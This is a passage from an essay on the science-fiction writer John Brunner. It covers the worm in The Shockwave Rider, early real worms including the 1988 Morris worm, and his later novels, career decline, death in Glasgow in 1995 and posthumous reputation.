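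The paper opens with Brunner's description of the tapeworm. Shoch and Hupp thought an all-powerful version "quite beyond our current capabilities" but found the basic model very provocative. In their acknowledgements they thank a colleague, S. Weyer, for pointing out the novel's relevance when they first experimented with such programs. They had described a similar scheme based on the film *The Blob*, in which a program would grow at night and shrink in the morning as people came in to work. Brunner therefore gave them the name and a vivid comparison, but probably not the original idea. Stewart (2019), in *Happy birthday Morris worm*, thinks he may have been the fan who told them about Brunner, but the acknowledgement is better evidence because it dates from the time. Stewart also remembers Brunner visiting PARC and discussing how he had anticipated this side of networking.

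In an incident that could have come from the novel, the researchers left a small worm running one night and returned to find that dozens of machines had crashed, some of them behind locked doors. They suspected that a copy had become corrupted as it spread, so that it crashed each computer it entered and then tried to spread to more. Unlike Haflinger, who wanted his worm to be unstoppable, Shoch and Hupp had built in a way to stop theirs. They sent out a special message that stopped every worm, but 100 machines around the building had already crashed.

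Programs that moved by themselves were also older than the novel. In the early 1970s B. Thomas, of the American firm Bolt Beranek and Newman, wrote Creeper for the Arpanet, the research network from which the internet grew. Creeper would start to print a file, stop, move to another computer and continue there. R. Tomlinson wrote a version that sometimes copied itself, and a program called Reaper moved through the network, finding the copies and logging them out.

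David Gerrold wrote about a self-spreading program before Brunner did, in *When Harlie Was One*, a novel that the security researcher Steve Bellovin dates to 1972. In its subplot, a program named VIRUS dials telephone numbers at random until it reaches another computer, which it then infects. Its inventor plans to sell a cure called VACCINE, but noise on a telephone line alters VIRUS and the cure stops working. Shoch and Hupp suspected that something similar had gone wrong at Xerox.

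Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, nevertheless says in *The Internet Worm Incident* that Brunner was apparently the first to describe a worm. He defines a worm as a program that runs independently and sends complete working copies of itself to other machines. A virus adds itself to other programs and runs only when they do. Gerrold's invention falls somewhere between the two, because it infiltrates a computer's existing software but finds the next computer to infect on its own. Whether Brunner was first therefore depends a good deal on the definition.

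Gregory Benford, an American physicist and science-fiction writer, has a rival claim. According to the news site File 770, he says he told Brunner about self-copying code in 1969, after trying some out while working at a laboratory in Livermore, California. Benford published "The Scarred Man", a story that used the idea, in 1970, before *The Shockwave Rider* appeared. The only evidence for the conversation is his own recollection. Brunner did have the tapeworm image by 1969, since the trains in *The Jagged Orbit*, published that year, are "segmented, tapeworm fashion" into single-seat compartments, which separate and join up again along almost ten million routes.

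### The worm of 1988

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm on the internet, which then had about 60,000 computers. It spread to thousands of them and infected many repeatedly, until they could do no other work. Markoff (1988), in *The Computer Jam*, traced the overload to a bad choice Morris made. The worm normally left a computer alone if it detected a copy already there, but Morris feared that somebody would fake that signal, so he made the worm ignore it one time in ten, which was far too often.

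The Los Angeles Times' *FBI Seeks Talk With Computer Virus Suspect* reports that Morris's mother told the Associated Press he had read *The Shockwave Rider* in his teens and that it first raised questions in his mind about computer viruses. Saffo says the same newspaper called it one of "the most tattered books" in his room. This is good evidence that Morris knew the novel well, but it does not explain why he released the program. Markoff, who spoke to Morris's friends, wrote that Morris wanted only to prove it could be done. Spafford thought the motive was still a mystery and was impatient with people who claimed to know it.

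The technicians in Brunner's novel never find a cure for the worm, but programmers at several universities took Morris's worm apart and sent out fixes within about two days. Most machines were back on the network by 8 November. Some of the novel's admirers sided with Morris. Saffo met a schoolboy who kept a dog-eared copy of the book and had taped a picture of Morris next to his computer.

### Prediction and warning

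Brunner's best forecasts are about power. He saw that once a network links people's records, anyone who can read or change those records has power over the people in them, and that ordinary citizens would be the last to know what their own files contained. He was also right that self-spreading programs would be a lasting nuisance. He was less accurate about equipment. His advanced society still stores its data on tape, and he imagined one continental network under federal control, whereas the real one is worldwide and has many owners.

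Much of the rest already existed. A reader at File 770 points out that email dates from 1971 and that the educational system PLATO had bulletin boards by 1973, the year a public one opened in Berkeley. The same reader traces Hearing Aid to the anonymous party lines that phone phreaks set up, and concludes that Brunner only had to pay close attention. The list is fair, but the conclusion makes his job sound too easy. Few people had used any of these things in 1975, and Brunner had to work out what life would be like when a whole country depended on them.

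Recent admirers make larger claims. Miller (2026), in *OMAC YOUR ENTHUSIASM (20)*, writes that no author of the period was "more precognitive" than Brunner. *The Shockwave Rider by John Brunner* (2026) quotes the novelist Pat Cadigan's opinion that Brunner saw the future better than Toffler did, and suggests that this was because Brunner imagined the future while Toffler predicted it. A novelist does have to decide how people will live with a new machine, which a forecaster can leave vague.

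Brunner himself was more modest about his foresight. Early in 1975 he gave a talk, "Science Fiction and the Larger Lunacy", in a lecture series at the Institute of Contemporary Arts in London. Gollancz published the series as *Science fiction at large* (1976). The talk attacked pseudo-science, and his dislike of false claims to knowledge gave him good reason not to claim he could predict the future. Smith reads all the near-future novels, like *The Sheep Look Up*, as warnings about futures that were possible but not inevitable. In the speech that Vector printed in 1972, Brunner compared science fiction to a distorting mirror that reflects the hopes and fears of its own time. He said he was always conscious of thinking in the present as he wrote. Events had already overtaken many of his imagined futures, and he consigned those to "a limbo of unrealisable possibilities".

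## Why did his career decline, and how has he been judged since?

After *The Shockwave Rider* came out in 1975, Brunner published no new science-fiction novel for five years. Excluding revisions of older books, the checklist in *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* lists eleven new novels of all kinds from 1970 to 1975, and only ten from the last twenty years of his life.

He was short of money before the slowdown began. According to the University of Liverpool catalogue, financial trouble in the early 1970s sent him back to space opera, though not in the style of his Ace books. In *Total Eclipse* (1974), researchers on a distant planet try to learn why its people died out after only three thousand years of civilisation. The encyclopedia cites the novel as an example of how much fluency and enthusiasm he had lost. His next attempt at a major success was outside science fiction.

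### Five years on a steamboat race

*The Great Steamboat Race* (1983) is a massive historical novel about a real race on the Mississippi between the *Natchez* and the *Robert E. Lee*, over the Fourth of July weekend of 1870. Black Gate's *Vintage Treasures* notes that Brunner wrote nothing else like it, and suggests that he was following John Jakes, an American writer of sword-and-sorcery adventures who turned to historical fiction with *The Bastard* in 1974. That book began a series that eventually sold 55 million copies, and several science-fiction writers tried to do the same. Brunner decided on his novel in about 1975, which fits this explanation, but it is still a guess at his motives.

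The fullest account of what followed comes from the American science-fiction writer Robert Silverberg, a friend of Brunner's for decades. Black Gate's *Robert Silverberg on the Tragic Death of John Brunner* quotes at length from his March 1996 column in *Asimov's*, an American magazine. Brunner worked on the book from 1976 to 1981, and in that time the editor who had bought it and the agent who had sold it both died. Ballantine published it in February 1983, and it failed completely. Silverberg thought the effort had weakened Brunner's health and emptied his bank account, and that he "was never the same again".

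Brunner published *The Infinitive of Go* and *Players at the Game of People* in 1980, so Silverberg's further claim that he did no other work in those years can't be quite right unless he had finished both novels earlier. But two short novels in five years earned him far less than he was used to.

Nobody has established why the steamboat book sold so badly. One Black Gate reader, who finished it "more from obligation than enjoyment", thought that Brunner had given up his greatest strength, speculation, while Jakes had brought the violent action of his fantasies into historical fiction. The market may have mattered as much. Silverberg's long historical novel *Lord of Darkness* (1983) also met with indifference. Brunner still thought his research worth describing to other writers, and the BSFA's *Focus* published his article about it in autumn 1983.

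### The later novels

*The Crucible of Time* (1983) appeared in the same year as the steamboat novel and is a much stronger example of his late work. It has no human characters. An intelligent species lives on a planet whose solar system is passing through a crowded region of space, and the resulting catastrophes repeatedly wreck its civilisation. In episodes spread over a very long time, its thinkers work out that the planet is doomed and develop the technology, much of it biological, to leave.

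Smith believes that this planet is Earth in the far future. In his interview with the Middletown Public Library, he credits the critic Gary Westfahl with noticing the clue, a character's reference to a long-extinct civilisation of vertebrates. In a speech that year, Brunner similarly concluded with regret that if anyone from Earth ever reached the stars, they would come not from our civilisation but from "a very different one". The novel is therefore gloomy about humanity but hopeful about intelligence, a combination Brunner had not tried in the four near-future novels.

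*The Tides of Time* followed in 1984 and *The Shift Key* in 1987. Kerosina Books, a small firm in Surrey, published *The Days of March* (1988), his novel about the early nuclear disarmament campaign. Barratt considered it one of Brunner's most significant works. Brunner then published *Children of the Thunder* (1989), *A Maze of Stars* (1991) and his last novel, *Muddle Earth* (1993). In the 1980s he also began a novel called "Brother to Dragons, Companion to Owls", a phrase from Job's lament in the Bible, but left it unfinished.

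*A Maze of Stars* returns to the idea of an ancient starship, which Brunner had used in his 1960 Ace novel *Sanctuary in the Sky*. This ship is conscious, and it revisits the human colonies it planted across part of the galaxy long ago to see what has become of them, which let Brunner invent a new society at every stop. Smith calls the book a sentimental favourite. The encyclopedia's entry is less enthusiastic, treating the novel as evidence that Brunner meant to join the revival of British space opera then under way with Iain M. Banks's early novels, though he seldom seemed comfortable with the new style's exuberance.

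### What went wrong

Silverberg's explanation, that one disastrous book ruined Brunner, accounts well for the gap after 1975 but not for the trouble before it. According to the encyclopedia, Brunner was already openly disappointed that his major novels had won prizes and critical attention but had not freed him from commercial writing. The entry calls his naivety "humanly touching, but fatal to his career", and argues that the books suffered as well, because he had to go on writing adventure fiction he no longer believed in.

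Illness slowed him too, though accounts differ on when it began. The encyclopedia reports uncertain health for "some years" before his death, while the Liverpool catalogue reports about twenty years of it. Silverberg says that Brunner's blood-pressure medicine badly impaired his ability to write. That would explain much of his decline in the 1990s, but it doesn't explain the late 1970s as well, when he was evidently healthy enough to research and write a very long historical novel.

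Brunner's wife Marjorie, who had handled his dealings with publishers, died in 1986. Silverberg counts her death among the blows from which he did not recover. Brunner still published five new novels from 1986 to 1995, as many as in the previous ten years, so her death probably harmed his relations with publishers more than his output.

Those relations were already poor. Barratt, a friend, admitted that Brunner could be irascible and that his temper had caused rifts with some publishers. He attributed this to perfectionism and a strong sense of honour, which left Brunner "genuinely bewildered and hurt" when others in the business behaved less well. He added that Brunner was deeply grateful when someone quietly calmed him down, but that few people took the trouble. Barratt's account is sympathetic and was written within days of the death, but Brunner did have real grievances. For instance,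 Penguin had to restore the text of *The Productions of Time* for its 1970 edition, three years after the novel's publication in New York. A reviewer in the journal *Foundation*, quoted by the University of Illinois Press, described the career portrayed in Smith's book as a tragedy in which "personal flaws amplified bad luck".

Both the encyclopedia and Fancyclopedia suggest that his left-wing politics lost him readers in America. The encyclopedia adds that he often stated his opinions in public, and that they were further to the left than was usual among American science-fiction writers of his generation. This explanation is plausible but hard to test. *Stand on Zanzibar* is full of attacks on the United States, yet it won the Hugo at an American convention. American publishers did not drop him either. Eight of his last ten novels first appeared in New York, seven of them from Ballantine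 or its science-fiction imprint, Del Rey. Theaker, summarising Smith, gives the broader explanation that American readers found Brunner too pessimistic and too unpredictable. A reader who had enjoyed one of his books could not be sure the next would be anything like it, which would have hurt his sales whatever his politics.

According to the blogger Myrhaf's summary of Silverberg's essay, Brunner said in the summer of 1983 that all his books were out of print and that no publisher was interested in his future work. This was too bleak an account of his position in America, where Ballantine reissued one of his 1970s novels that same year and Del Rey published *The Crucible of Time* and then *The Tides of Time*. It was closer to the truth in Britain. The BBC's 2019 article on him, quoted by Black Gate, reports that much of his work had fallen out of print there by his middle age, and that he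 had to sell his London home and move to Somerset.

Ten years later his situation was worse. In a convention speech that Silverberg dated to a couple of years before his column, Brunner spoke openly about the collapse of his career and said he hoped a publisher might give him proofreading work to help pay his bills. Silverberg found the speech "astonishingly sad".

### What he kept

Brunner kept his standing in fandom. He was guest of honour at ConStellation, the 1983 Worldcon, a few months after the steamboat novel failed, and Fancyclopedia lists convention honours for him every year from 1991 to 1994. He was also entertaining on stage. At the 1970 Worldcon in Heidelberg, he astonished his colleagues and the audience by conducting the Hugo ceremony in fluent German, which nobody had known he spoke.

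Smith's book gives Theaker the impression that Brunner was unpopular on the convention scene. The novelist Christopher Priest, a friend, offered a possible explanation in an obituary printed in the science-fiction newsletter *Ansible 98* (Langford, 1995). Priest wrote that Brunner put on "a defensive veneer" away from home and was often uncomfortable company, but at home was a generous host and an adventurous cook, with the largest collection of folk and jazz records Priest had ever seen. Brunner also helped young writers and told them exactly what he thought of their work, as Priest knew from experience.

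He also kept selling short stories while finding it harder and harder to place novels. Barratt thought the stories were as sharp as ever, and Smith singles out "The First since Ancient Persia" (1990) as one of the neglected later works. The last story Brunner saw in print was a comic tribute to the humorist A. P. Herbert in the magazine *Beyond*. *Asimov's* published another of his stories in the same issue as Silverberg's column.

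According to the Liverpool catalogue, he remained as prolific as before. He published fewer novels, which contradicts this, but he may well have been writing more than he could sell. His papers include 14 unpublished novels, novellas and collections, and 108 unpublished short stories out of a total of 261. Many of the typescripts are undated, so it is unclear from them how much of this work he wrote in his last years.

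### Glasgow, August 1995

Silverberg had heard that, not long before his death, Brunner decided to write a major new novel that would restore his standing and his savings. To keep his head clear for it, Brunner stopped taking his blood pressure medicine. Though his account was secondhand, Silverberg was sure that this decision contributed to Brunner's death.

Brunner went to Glasgow for the 1995 Worldcon, where he was due to speak on several panels. Langford saw him "bustling suavely" through the fan area. Brunner then had a stroke in his hotel. He died on the afternoon of Friday 25 August, aged 60, with his second wife, LiYi Tan Brunner, and two friends holding his hand.

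Reports from the time agree that Brunner died of a stroke, and they are better evidence than the later accounts that give the cause as a heart attack. Langford reported a stroke in his newsletter dated 7 September, as did Bostick (1995) in *Re: R.I.P. John Brunner*. Within three days of the death, Bostick's notice was circulating among the Cypherpunks, a mailing list for people who wanted to protect privacy with cryptography. He asked them to honour a novelist who had foreseen much of what concerned them.

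At the Hugo ceremony that weekend Silverberg gave a short tribute, which Langford called simple and word-perfect. The audience stood and applauded for four minutes. About fifty people attended the secular funeral in Taunton on 6 September. Priest wrote that Brunner's death was a profound shock but no surprise to those who had been in touch with him, and that every conversation of the previous two or three years had been "spiked with his unhappiness, frustration and disappointment".

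### Back in print

Almost all of Brunner's books were out of print when he died. Most are now easy to get as e-books, in Britain through SF Gateway, a digital list of older science fiction. Theaker complains of "appalling typos" in some of them. Printed editions have been fewer. In 2014 Gollancz published *The Sheep Look Up* and *The Shockwave Rider* in one volume with *The Traveller in Black*, a set of linked fantasy stories about a wanderer who grants people's wishes exactly as spoken. Some readers prefer these stories to anything else he wrote, and Langford reread them before the funeral. In 2017 the Australian writer Damien Broderick published a much longer version of *Threshold of Eternity*, one of Brunner's first Ace novels.

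Brunner left his papers to the Science Fiction Foundation, a British research body he had helped set up in 1970. They fill 125 boxes at the University of Liverpool, which also has the Hugo he won for *Stand on Zanzibar* and 94 crosswords, ciphers and quizzes. The foundation's journal dedicated its Spring 1997 issue to him. He had written its first article, in 1972, in which he posed what he considered the central question of the time: "will we, or will we not, survive the consequences of our own ingenuity?"

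Smith's *John Brunner* (2013) was the first intensive study of Brunner's life and work. Smith drew on letters, columns and speeches scattered through fanzines to show that Brunner's whole career deserves attention, not only the prizewinning books. Theaker found the study persuasive but regretted that it seldom quotes more than a line or two of Brunner at a time, so readers must trust Smith's paraphrases. He also thought a proper biography would be worth having, but nobody has yet written one.

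General readers mostly know Brunner for his predictions. The Millions' *The Weird 1969 New Wave Sci-Fi Novel* (2013) checks *Stand on Zanzibar* point by point and counts a popular leader called President Obomi among its successes. The BBC article of 2019 adds the "stardropper" of a 1962 novella, an addictive gadget similar to a portable media player. The Open University's *The Sheep Look Up* finds the climate crisis in the novel of the same name, along with a celebrity president who spreads misinformation in tweet-length slogans. The environmental parallels are substantial, but President Obomi's name is a coincidence. Such lists also tend to omit the failed predictions, and they direct readers to the same three or four books.

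According to the encyclopedia's entry, last updated in October 2025, Brunner's doubts about whether humanity can adapt make him seem more contemporary now than in the 1990s. In the entry, his reputation rests on two groups of books, the early space operas and the novels of 1968 to 1975. SF Gateway's *On This Day* (2015) quoted that verdict on the twentieth anniversary of his death. The verdict leaves out everything he published after *The Shockwave Rider*, and Smith would add at least *The Crucible of Time* and *A Maze of Stars*.
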